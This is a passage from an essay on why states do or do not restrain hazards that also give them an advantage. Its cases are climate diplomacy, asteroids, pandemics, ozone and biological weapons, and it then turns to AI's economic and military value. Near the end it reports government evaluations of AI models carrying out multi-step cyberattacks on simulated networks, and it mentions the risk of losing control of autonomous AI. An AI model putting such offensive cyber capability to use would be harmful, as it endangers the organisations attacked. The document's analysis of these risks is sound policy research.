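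The UN Security Council first voted on a general resolution on climate and security on 13 December 2021. Ireland and Niger wrote the draft, and 113 countries sponsored it. It described the effects of climate change as "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability" (UN Security Council, 2021) and would have required the Secretary-General to make climate risks a central part of the UN's plans for preventing conflict. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) calls it a relatively modest text. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, India voted against it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

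At the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), Russia's delegate said that the draft assumed an automatic link between climate and conflict, and so distracted attention from the real causes of particular wars. He also feared that, because climate change affects the whole world, the draft would give other states a pretext to put almost any country on the Council's agenda and interfere in its affairs.

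India objected that Council members, many of them among the largest historical emitters, would be taking decisions without most developing countries. Its delegate accused rich states of using security to hide their failure to deliver promised climate finance, and said they should provide $1 trillion. The UN reports that China made a similar complaint about responsibility and warned against the "securitization" of climate issues. Kenya voted for the draft but shared some of these doubts. Its delegate pointed out that some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed away from earlier commitments at the Glasgow climate talks the month before.

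None of the three objectors denied that climate change was a serious problem. Their argument resembles Hobson and Corry's worry about powerful states that speak in humanity's name. Russia also had a reason to resist that its delegate did not mention, since its budget depends heavily on oil and gas. Still, the vote is weak evidence about the strategic prize, because the draft would not have obliged anyone to burn less fuel. The United States and Britain, both oil and gas producers, could support it while giving up almost nothing. The Glasgow talks are better evidence because the text there did concern fuel. India, with China's support, won a last-minute change to the promise on coal power, from "phase out" to "phase down".

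The American position has since changed. At a Council debate in 2025, the American delegate wanted the UN to go "back to basics" and work directly on peace and security. He complained that one permanent member, evidently China, produced more than 26% of the world's greenhouse gases and undercut its competitors. The UN reports that China suggested the Council could study climate and conflict case by case. The Planetary Security Initiative (2026) now regards the Trump administration as a bigger obstacle than China. The United States was a major fuel producer and a rival of China in both 2021 and 2025, so the change owes more to who was in office than to the size of the prize, which fits Sears's emphasis on what leaders believe.

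Climate security has become part of the UN's routine work. In *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council*, Kyed and Chambers (2026) note that it has never gained a formal mandate of its own but now features in 11 missions. These missions deal with how warming affects conflict, while national governments still make the decisions about fuel.

### When restraint becomes the threat

Western leaders have often called climate change an emergency, but none has rationed carbon at home or launched cyberattacks on high-emission plants abroad. After 2001, their countries accepted mass surveillance and foreign wars to fight terrorism. McLaren and Corry are not fully convinced by the common explanation that climate change has no obvious enemy, because governments imposed drastic measures against Covid-19, which had no such enemy either.

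They suggest that a different securitization has succeeded. In what they call societal security, the referent object is a group's identity or way of life. The threat can then be climate policy, climate protest or migration, while warming itself gets less attention. They trace the idea to the position, associated with the first President Bush at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation".

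Their evidence comes from laws, court cases, journalism and other scholars' research on rich Western countries. In the first three months of 2021, American state legislators proposed more than 30 bills to restrict protest, many with direct support from the oil and gas industries. Britain's Public Order Act of 2023 made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to objects in ways that disrupt key infrastructure, including oil and gas facilities. A British home secretary had accused environmental protesters of "undermining our way of life and our freedoms". When an Australian court jailed a climate activist, the premier of New South Wales used almost the same words.

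This evidence can be read another way. Any government would probably act against people who blocked a motorway, whatever their cause, and the British measures were also a response to Black Lives Matter protests. McLaren and Corry chose cases to illustrate an argument and did not measure how common such language is. Their evidence on energy policy is stronger. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments had an urgent security reason to use less fuel. They cut fuel taxes and planned new gas terminals, which would take two or three years to build, and nuclear plants, which would take ten to fifteen. They did not ration petrol or organise a mass programme of home insulation.

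The humanity frame treats a dangerous thing as a threat to everyone and restraint as the protection. If McLaren and Corry are right, supporters of fossil fuels have reversed this frame by presenting restraint as a threat to a way of life that depends on the fuels and needs protection. Governments can then use police powers and public money to keep the fuel flowing. The argument also works without a foreign rival, since protesters, migrants or unpopular officials can serve as the enemy. A government that wanted to resist limits on AI could make the same argument once enough jobs and services depended on the technology.

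This reversal also favours remedies that leave the way of life alone. McLaren and Corry expect growing interest in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and in reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Both might help, but even the promise of them makes it easier to delay cutting emissions.

### Leaders' sense of time

A rival explanation puts less weight on fuel and more on sovereign states' assumption that their future is open-ended. In *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) argue that leaders who took seriously a warning that humanity could end would have reason to accept limits on sovereignty, as Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell urged in their 1955 manifesto on nuclear war.

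In a later article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov compare the atomic talks of the 1940s with the international climate debates of 1987–1992 and find the same two reactions in both. Those who called the danger existential ended up challenging the system of sovereign states. Policy makers working within that system tended to reinterpret the danger as one humanity could survive indefinitely.

The outcome of the climate debates fits their account well. In 1988 a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto warned that the consequences of a changing atmosphere could be second only to those of a global nuclear war, and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The convention that governments signed four years later treated this emergency as a problem for long-term management. It reaffirmed the sovereignty of states, set no binding cuts, and aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a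 safe level, slowly enough for economic development to continue.

A prize still seems necessary to explain which states resisted limits on emissions and how hard. Saudi Arabia, whose economy depends on oil, fought them much harder than Germany did, though both are sovereign states and nothing suggests that their leaders had very different ideas about time. The position that McLaren and Corry trace to Bush at Rio, where the climate talks ended, also defended how Americans lived. In 1987 about two dozen countries and the European Community had agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for which companies could find substitutes, and the other states joined later. The state system and its sense of time were the same in the ozone and climate negotiations, so they cannot explain why the results differed.

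The case of Pacific island states fits both explanations, so it cannot help us choose between them. These states have little fuel income to lose, as the prize argument requires, but rising seas also let them imagine the end of their own territory, which fits the argument about time. The two explanations may also reinforce each other, since diplomacy between sovereign states gives anyone who profits from a danger a respectable way to call it permanent and manageable.

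### When the safer substitute becomes a prize

How much a country loses by giving up a fuel depends on how good the substitute is. If a country gives up a fuel worth 10 for a substitute worth 7, it loses 3 and will want some assurance that its rivals are making the same sacrifice. If the substitute is worth 12, the country will switch whatever its rivals do, without needing a treaty or inspectors.

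The prices of solar power and batteries, which can replace fossil fuels, both fell by about 90% after 2010. In many countries a new solar plant is now the cheapest source of additional electricity. Countries also compete to lead these industries, and China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries. This lead is not a strategic prize in the full sense, because the benefit comes from the remedy rather than from the hazard. But it still gives a country an advantage over its rivals, so clean energy can be used to test whether competition over a substitute makes restraint on fossil fuels easier.

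Some recent evidence suggests that demand for cheap electricity can also reduce reliance on fossil fuels. In the first half of 2025, the world's solar and wind output grew by more than total electricity demand did, and renewable sources generated more electricity than coal. China's carbon dioxide emissions, which had driven much of the global increase since 2000, were roughly flat that year. Households and businesses in Pakistan have bought so many cheap Chinese solar panels that the country needs less imported gas than its government had planned for. When India voted against the 2021 draft UN Security Council resolution on climate and security, its delegate said the country ranked fourth in the world in renewable capacity and promised 500 gigawatts of non-fossil capacity by 2030. A government can reject the idea that climate change is a global security threat and still reduce the danger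 because it wants the electricity.

But global emissions reached a record in the same year. A new source of energy can grow quickly without displacing the old one. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 80 of them from fossil fuels. If its total use rises by 2 units in a year and its clean supply by 1.5, clean energy grows by 7.5%, but fossil fuel use still rises by half a unit. Solar power is also a poor replacement for fossil fuels in some uses, such as flying jets and making steel.

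Competition over substitutes for fossil fuels has had mixed effects. Chinese subsidies and rivalry among Chinese manufacturers helped make solar panels cheap for everyone. But the United States has put heavy tariffs on Chinese panels and batteries, which make the safer option more expensive for Americans. A 2025 law also ended many American tax credits for wind and solar power early and denied others to projects with close ties to China. That year China restricted exports of some battery technology. When the United States complained in the Security Council about a high-emitting country that undercut its competitors, it treated climate change partly as a trade contest.

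Depending on a foreign maker of solar panels is less dangerous than depending on a foreign supplier of oil, because an oil importer needs regular deliveries, while a panel produces electricity for decades after purchase. That should make panels easier to accept, even from a rival. But countries that depend on selling fuel lose more as solar power improves. Russian officials have treated the move to clean energy as a threat to their economy and as something outsiders are imposing on them.

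So far, a cheap substitute has made restraint easier for countries that import fuel and are willing to buy from China, the leading manufacturer. It has helped much less with countries that export fuel or see China as an adversary. Price only partly explains this, because many governments also subsidised clean energy or required companies to use it.

### Whether AI has such a substitute

Narrow AI, the nearest candidate to replace general models, already does what governments and companies want in some fields. A system that predicts protein shapes can help design drugs without being able to write software or run a business. But no collection of narrow systems yet does the range of office work and programming that companies buy general models for.

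The comparison with solar power also fails for a more basic reason. People buy coal for its energy, not its carbon dioxide, so engineers could look for another way to produce the same electricity without the emissions. But AI customers pay for systems that can plan and carry out long tasks without help, and those abilities are central to the fear of losing control. In this respect AI is closer to the bomb than to coal. Some other dangers of AI are easier to separate from what customers want. For example, a developer could remove detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model, and most customers would not miss it.

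A general AI system that people could reliably control would be a closer equivalent of solar power. If making a system controllable didn't reduce its performance, companies would have little reason to refuse, and states could adopt such systems without waiting for their rivals. If it made systems noticeably weaker or slower to build, each state would again worry about falling behind. A controllable system would also still be useful as a weapon, so it would reduce the risk of losing control without ending military rivalry. Anyone can see that a solar panel burns no fuel, but no one can yet show by inspection that a highly capable AI system is safe.

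## Asteroids, pandemics, ozone loss and biological weapons

Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels are both useful to states, and states have failed to give up either. That fits the prize argument, but it also fits the gloomier view that governments cooperate badly against every common danger. Hazards that are of little use to states help distinguish the two views. Asteroids and natural pandemics are the usual examples. Biological weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer lie somewhere in between, because both had some value and governments agreed to give them up.

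### An asteroid that might have hit in 2032

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured well over a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. Later that year the UN General Assembly backed the creation of two bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects the observatories and space agencies that track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which the European Space Agency chairs, works out how a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid. Its members include NASA and the Russian and Chinese space agencies.

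Their procedures were seriously tested in early 2025. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile had spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* puts its width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to devastate a local area but not to threaten humanity. According to Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, an impact would have released the energy of 2 to 30 megatons of TNT, roughly 130 to 2,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

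The network issues a formal notice when the chance of an impact passes 1%. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), dated 29 January, put the chance at 1.3% and went to the planning group and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. New observations at first raised the figure because they ruled out many orbits that would have missed Earth, so those that would have hit made up a larger share of the rest. The chance peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by 23 February, according to IAWN's final notice (2025). Astronomers had said all along that this was the most likely outcome, according to WBHM's *The odds of a ‘city-killer’ asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025).

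The episode tested little beyond the warning system. ESA (2025) explained that if the chance of impact had stayed above 1%, the planning group would have sent recommendations to the UN and might have begun to compare ways of deflecting the asteroid. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Apart from India, hardly any country along that strip could have launched a deflection mission, so the United States or Europe might have had to pay to protect people in Bogotá or Lagos. Too weak a push could also have moved the impact from one country to another. Governments would have found it much harder to agree on a deflection than on exchanging telescope data.

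NASA had already shown that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's course. In September 2022 its DART probe flew into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened its nearly twelve-hour orbit by about 33 minutes, and NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The mission cost about $325 million. In 2024 ESA launched a probe to inspect the result, and China has announced a deflection test of its own. If countries competed to be the best at deflecting asteroids, everyone would be safer, whichever country won.

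### Pushing an asteroid the wrong way

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that a country able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Suppose a deflection system could shift an asteroid's path by ten Earth radii. A circle of that radius has a hundred times the area of Earth's disc, so, ignoring gravity, the system could redirect about 99 passing asteroids into Earth for every one that was already going to hit. Because large impacts are so rare, Sagan and Ostro thought misuse might be the greater danger. They favoured finding asteroids early but not building a deflection system until one was needed.

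An asteroid would make a poor weapon, though, and a state with nuclear missiles would have little use for one. The attacker might have to wait years for it to arrive, observatories in many countries would detect it on its way, and a small error could send it to the wrong continent.

A nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a large asteroid at short notice. Asteroids could therefore give nuclear states another argument for keeping part of their arsenals, even though no state gains anything from the asteroids themselves. In 2014 American government auditors reported that officials were keeping some old warhead components while they considered whether they might be needed for planetary defence.

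### Whether asteroids are simply cheap to deal with

Low cost and rarity may explain the calm around asteroids just as well as the lack of a strategic prize does. Tracking them takes telescopes and computers, and doesn't require closing factories. An object the size of 2024 YR4 hits Earth about once every few thousand years, and one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs roughly once every hundred million years. Leaders can leave the subject to astronomers because it almost never needs a political decision.

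The explanations overlap, since cooperation requires so little sacrifice partly because nobody has to give up an asteroid they wanted. A government that scraps its warheads loses something even if the scrapping is cheap. Only one of the explanations would apply if a worthless hazard were expensive to stop. If a comet several kilometres wide were due in eighteen months, deflecting it might take the largest rockets and bombs of several rival states. Even with no prize at stake, those states would have to agree on who should command the mission and whose bombs to use. No such case has occurred, so experience with asteroids doesn't show how much states would cooperate if the expense were large.

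The calm around asteroids partly reflects neglect. Governments have no reason to preserve the hazard, but they still need a reason to spend money on reducing it. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and astronomers have still found only about half or fewer. Sears defines failure by whether states have done enough, and by that standard even planetary defence is not a clear success.

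### What states wanted during Covid-19

Pandemics are much more frequent and expensive than asteroid impacts. Covid-19 killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). No government had an interest in keeping the virus in circulation, yet the response did not go well, which suggests that the absence of a prize is not enough for good cooperation.

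The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox, but neither gave up its samples of the virus, which might still be useful. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958 and donated huge quantities of vaccine. The United States supplied money and experts, and in 1980, at a tense point in the Cold War, WHO declared the disease gone. Both countries said they needed their samples for research, and WHO's members have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy these last stocks.

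During Covid-19, states competed for vaccines. *Between the High Ideals and Reality*, a study of vaccine nationalism, reports that the United States tried in March 2020 to take over the German company CureVac, or at least to get exclusive access to its vaccine. Several rich governments and the European Union then signed their own contracts with manufacturers. The study found that by mid-January 2021, buyers with 14% of the world's people had secured about 60% of the 7 billion doses sold. That was nearly four doses for each of their inhabitants, and it left less than half a dose per person for everyone else.

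Early access to COVID-19 vaccines was very valuable. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated from reported deaths that vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in their first year of use. By the end of 2021, rich countries had vaccinated 75–80% of their populations, while low-income countries had vaccinated less than 10%, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

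Shao (2024), in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, suggests that governments placed large orders to insure themselves against the failure of some vaccines in development, rather than to hoard them. He notes that five buyers had ordered enough for at least twice their populations by late January 2021, but that the vaccines lasted only three to six months in storage. Insurance is a good explanation for orders placed in 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would work, but a weaker justification for keeping the surplus once several had worked.

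*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* simulated the pandemic in 152 countries up to the end of 2021 and found that sharing more of that surplus could have cut deaths substantially in poorer countries. Deaths would have increased to a limited extent in some donor countries, so long as the most vulnerable people still got their doses promptly. Rich countries would have had to keep their restrictions for longer, but fewer infections worldwide would have given the virus fewer chances to evolve, which would have helped the donors too.

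Governments also competed over research. In July 2020 Britain, Canada and the United States accused hackers linked to Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research, which Russia denied. Stealing a vaccine design does not make the disease worse, and the design can save lives in the country that stole it. Competition for doses also eased as factories made more. An arms race has no such natural end, because each side fears the weapons its rival adds.

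A virus comes closer to being both a hazard and a prize, because vaccine makers need either samples of it or its genetic sequence, and the country with the outbreak has both first. In December 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst affected by the H5N1 strain of bird flu, stopped sending samples to WHO's influenza network. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* explains that Indonesia objected to giving samples away with no assurance of fair access to the resulting vaccines. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework that links the sharing of influenza viruses to a supply of vaccines for countries that need them. Indonesia had nothing to gain from bird flu, but withholding samples was one of the few ways it could apply pressure.

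### A treaty with its central bargain missing

After Covid-19, governments spent more than three years negotiating a treaty to handle the next pandemic better. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that a committee of WHO's members approved the text on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted it by consensus the next day. The abstainers included Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). To reassure governments worried about their sovereignty, the agreement states that WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

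The United States took no part in the vote. President Trump had signed an order in January 2025 to leave WHO. The order also directed the Secretary of State to stop negotiating the agreement and declared that the agreement would not bind the United States (Federal Register, 2025).

Governments agreed on the pandemic treaty in 2025 partly by postponing the hardest question, what countries that share pathogens should receive in return. An annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" is supposed to answer it. Under the treaty, drug companies that join the system would make 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. The headline of KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) is right that the treaty is in limbo, but countries have not signed it and cannot do so until the World Health Assembly adopts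 the annex. It will take effect only after 60 of them have ratified it.

Rich countries want scientists to have immediate use of new genetic data. They point to January 2020, when Chinese researchers published the genome of the Covid-19 virus and vaccine developers could start work at once. Many poorer countries want users to accept binding obligations before they see the data, because they remember how long they waited for vaccines. KBIA describes a compromise in which access would be free but a company would have to sign a contract before selling a product. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to a non-profit, objects that the company could then refuse to sign, years after the poorer countries had given up their only leverage.

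The two sides' proposals have moved somewhat closer. In July 2026 a group of African states proposed that samples and raw data should stay with the countries that supplied them or with hosts those countries chose. The European Union proposed linking existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Buder (2026) notes in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that both plans include a network of laboratories under WHO coordination, legally binding contracts and a way to trace each sample. The plans differ on who holds the data and when a user's obligations begin. The Assembly had already extended the deadline by a year, to May 2027. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex, though members said they had made significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators plan to meet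 three more times before the deadline.

Meanwhile, the United States has been obtaining samples through its own deals. *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens*, published by Health Policy Watch, describes draft terms that required countries receiving health aid to hand over samples and genetic data within five days of detecting certain pathogens. The obligation would have lasted 25 years, although the aid ran only from 2026 to 2030. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes the deals, counts at least eleven countries that have signed agreements on samples. Most of the texts it examined give the partner country priority for resulting products only after American needs are met. The Center for Global Development (2026) reports that Zimbabwe and Ghana broke off talks over sharing data and samples.

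These disputes count against any strong version of the prize argument, in which states cooperate easily whenever a danger is useless to them. States agree that faster sharing would protect everyone, yet after a pandemic that killed millions they have spent years arguing over who must give what and when. The American withdrawal had little to do with a prize either. Trump's stated complaints were about WHO's handling of Covid-19 and the size of American payments. Still, the negotiators are arguing over how to divide the means of protection, and none of them is defending a right to keep the disease.

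### The chemicals that people could replace

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

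Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help with the cost. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. Every UN member has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

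Substitutes for CFCs helped a great deal in bringing about the 1987 treaty, though companies did not have all of them ready when it was signed. Hairspray makers could switch to other propellants fairly easily, but refrigeration needed new chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years and then came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It had the means to develop replacements, and they would sell better if its competitors had to abandon CFCs too. Some Europeans suspected that the American position was designed to help DuPont. As with solar panels, the substitute offered an advantage over competitors, which in this case gave a powerful company a reason to support restraint. The treaty then guaranteed a market for the replacements, which sped up their development.

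The costs were also low compared with the danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an American government estimate that compliance would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mainly skin cancer deaths avoided over many decades, would be worth more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted. Such long forecasts are uncertain, but the benefits would exceed the cost even if they had been overestimated fifty times over. In the terms of the worked example, restraint was the better choice for the United States whatever its rivals did, so it did not have to trust anybody.

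Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. Without entering a factory, scientists used air samples to discover that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising after 2012 and to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities took action.

The case is weak evidence about military rivalry, however, since no country expected its refrigerators to help it win a war.

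### Two superpowers and the same weapon

Biological weapons compare more closely with nuclear weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. No treaty obliged him to, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return.

American officials doubted biological weapons were worth much. Germs take days to make people ill, they drift with the wind, and some can spread back to the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon privately said it would answer a germ attack with them. Biological weapons were more attractive to poorer countries because they might be a cheap alternative to the bomb, and further American research would have shown those countries how to make them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe the American decision as an attempt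 to keep the weapons from spreading to adversaries, which also lowered the risk for everyone else.

Nixon could therefore give up a small prize partly because he kept a much larger one. In the worked example, if a lone builder gained 1 and its rival lost 1, instead of 40 each, any chance of catastrophe above about 0.5% would stop both from building.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but allows countries to keep germs for peaceful and protective work. The convention created no inspectors. Inspection would have been difficult, because a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory and can grow new stocks quickly. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see a useful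 sequence in how states first abandoned their own programmes for reasons of national security and then negotiated a common rule.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly enlarged its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, which Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued. Belfield's tribute, *Nathan Sears*, calls the programme the largest biological weapons programme ever and the only one with a capacity close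 to that of nuclear weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals, yet they reached opposite conclusions about biological weapons. Historians of the Soviet programme describe officials who did not believe that the Americans had really ended their programme, and biologists who won money for their field by promising new weapons. Both explanations fit Sears's emphasis on leaders' beliefs and domestic interests. They also show that the size of a prize depends on who is judging it, and that one government may misjudge what its rival wants.

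When the American government learned of the breach, it did not restart its own biological weapons programme, probably because it could still rely on nuclear deterrence. It would hardly have reacted as calmly to a secret Soviet programme of the same size to build a decisive weapon.

### Comparing the seven hazards

The AI row in the table below is based partly on talks about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. The United States and Russia had opposed a stronger text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so a single opponent could have blocked that text. Autonomous weapons are only one use of AI, but they make a useful comparison with biological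 weapons, which states agreed to ban outright.

The prize column leaves out any profit from the cure, and all the entries are rough judgements.

| Hazard | Size of the prize | Agreement on the danger | Substitute | Ease of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | None | High, though the risk seems remote | None needed | Easy with telescopes | Shared warnings, but no joint deflection of a real threat |
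| Pandemics | Almost none, except in samples | High | None needed | Hard if a country hides an outbreak | Smallpox eradicated; new treaty not yet in force |
| Ozone loss | Moderate, and commercial | Incomplete in 1987, high later | Good | Fairly easy from air samples | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Biological weapons | Small or moderate, and disputed | High | Nuclear weapons, for states that had them | Very hard | A ban, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
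| Nuclear weapons | Very large | High since the 1950s | None | Easy for tests, harder for hidden warheads | Limits and cuts, but no abolition |
| Fossil fuels | Large, but only partly relative | High among scientists and most governments | Good for electricity, poor for some other uses | Fairly easy | Clean energy growing, emissions still at a record |
| AI | Large, much of it expected | Disputed | Partial | Hard | No binding limits on the leading powers |

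The two hazards with the largest established prizes, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels, are also the ones that states have most clearly failed to give up. But there are only six cases, excluding AI, the case in question. If the other four count as successes, the chance that two failures assigned at random would be exactly those two is 1 in 15. If pandemics also count as a failure, the chance that the failures would include both large prizes rises to 1 in 5. If the Soviet breach makes biological weapons a failure too, it is 2 in 5. The apparent pattern therefore depends heavily on how one grades two mixed results. Hindsight also makes the argument look stronger than it is, as it did with Sears's list.

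The table also cannot separate the effect of the prize from the effects of other differences between the cases. Asteroids offer no prize, but they are also cheap to track. CFCs had good substitutes, brought little military advantage and left traces in the air, and any of these might have been enough to make the treaty work. With six cases and at least four possible causes, many explanations fit the table.

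Even these few cases show that a hazard's usefulness doesn't alone determine whether states cooperate against it. States may cooperate poorly against a hazard none of them wants, as in the pandemic talks, and they may give up something useful, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. The Cold War again provides a somewhat better comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox, signed a ban on biological weapons that the Soviet Union broke, and together built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Their cooperation was weaker where they thought the hazard was more useful. But eradicating smallpox also required much less trust, since a vaccinated population was safer whether or not the other side kept its word.

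## Whether AI is in fact both a prize and a danger

States have had nuclear weapons and burned coal long enough to know roughly what they gain from each. But most of what governments hope for from AI, and most of what researchers fear, has not happened yet. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give a first idea of how much of the benefit and the danger is already real.

### Revenue and output

Investors behave as if AI were valuable. Caixin Global (2026) puts total investment in AI at about $582 billion, and private investment in the United States at $286 billion. Those figures come from an automatically generated digest of Stanford University's *AI Index*, so they should be read with some caution. Customers are spending heavily too. By August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues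 (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, attribute its rise to programming and to "agentic" work, in which a system carries out a long task by itself.

Spending on AI shows that buyers expect a benefit, but it is a poor measure of how much more they produce. The Caixin digest reports productivity gains of 14% to 50%, presumably for particular kinds of work. The gain across a whole economy would then be smaller. If AI cut the time needed for a tenth of a country's work by 30%, total working time would fall by only 3%.

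In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found savings of about that size in Denmark. Workers they surveyed reported that AI tools saved them about 3% of their time, but official pay records showed no clear effect on their earnings or hours. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had sped them up. Both studies covered tools that are long out of date, so current models may do much better. But sales figures and users' impressions are still weak evidence of a national advantage.

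### Inventing first or spreading widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding would expect such a delay. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity only after firms throughout the economy learn to use them. That can take decades. The country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology most widely, which depends on how many ordinary engineers and technicians it trains. Ding therefore disputes the familiar idea that a country rises by inventing a new industry and dominating it while it is young.

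Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to how widely American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. A century later, Japan's success in consumer electronics and memory chips led many Americans to expect Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that one reason is that computing spread further through the American economy.

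If AI follows this pattern, being first to reach a new level of capability brings only a small part of the economic prize. A government could let a rival reach it some months earlier and still gain more if its own companies and hospitals made better use of the technology. However, Ding's theory rests on a few cases that each took decades, and it explains economic growth better than sudden military change. None of the technologies he studied could do much of the research needed to improve itself.

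The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view from the technical side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption. Adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity was, and expect its effects to be large but gradual. They think people can keep control of it with familiar methods such as monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes.

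Their argument seems weakest in AI research and intelligence work, the two areas that matter most to whether AI is a strategic prize. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready. An intelligence service that wants to break into a foreign network does not have to persuade a hospital board or retrain a workforce.

### Cyber skill and other military uses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack computer systems. In 2023 the best models could manage apprentice-level tasks. By 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they were starting to complete tasks that usually require someone with at least ten years' experience.

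AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations. The networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore suggest what a model could do to a poorly protected organisation, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would fare against a military network.

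Governments can use the same skill to spy, to sabotage or to find weaknesses in their own systems. *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the most advanced models can also be used for intelligence analysis and military planning, and notes that China's army has been looking for ways to use language models in its command and intelligence work.

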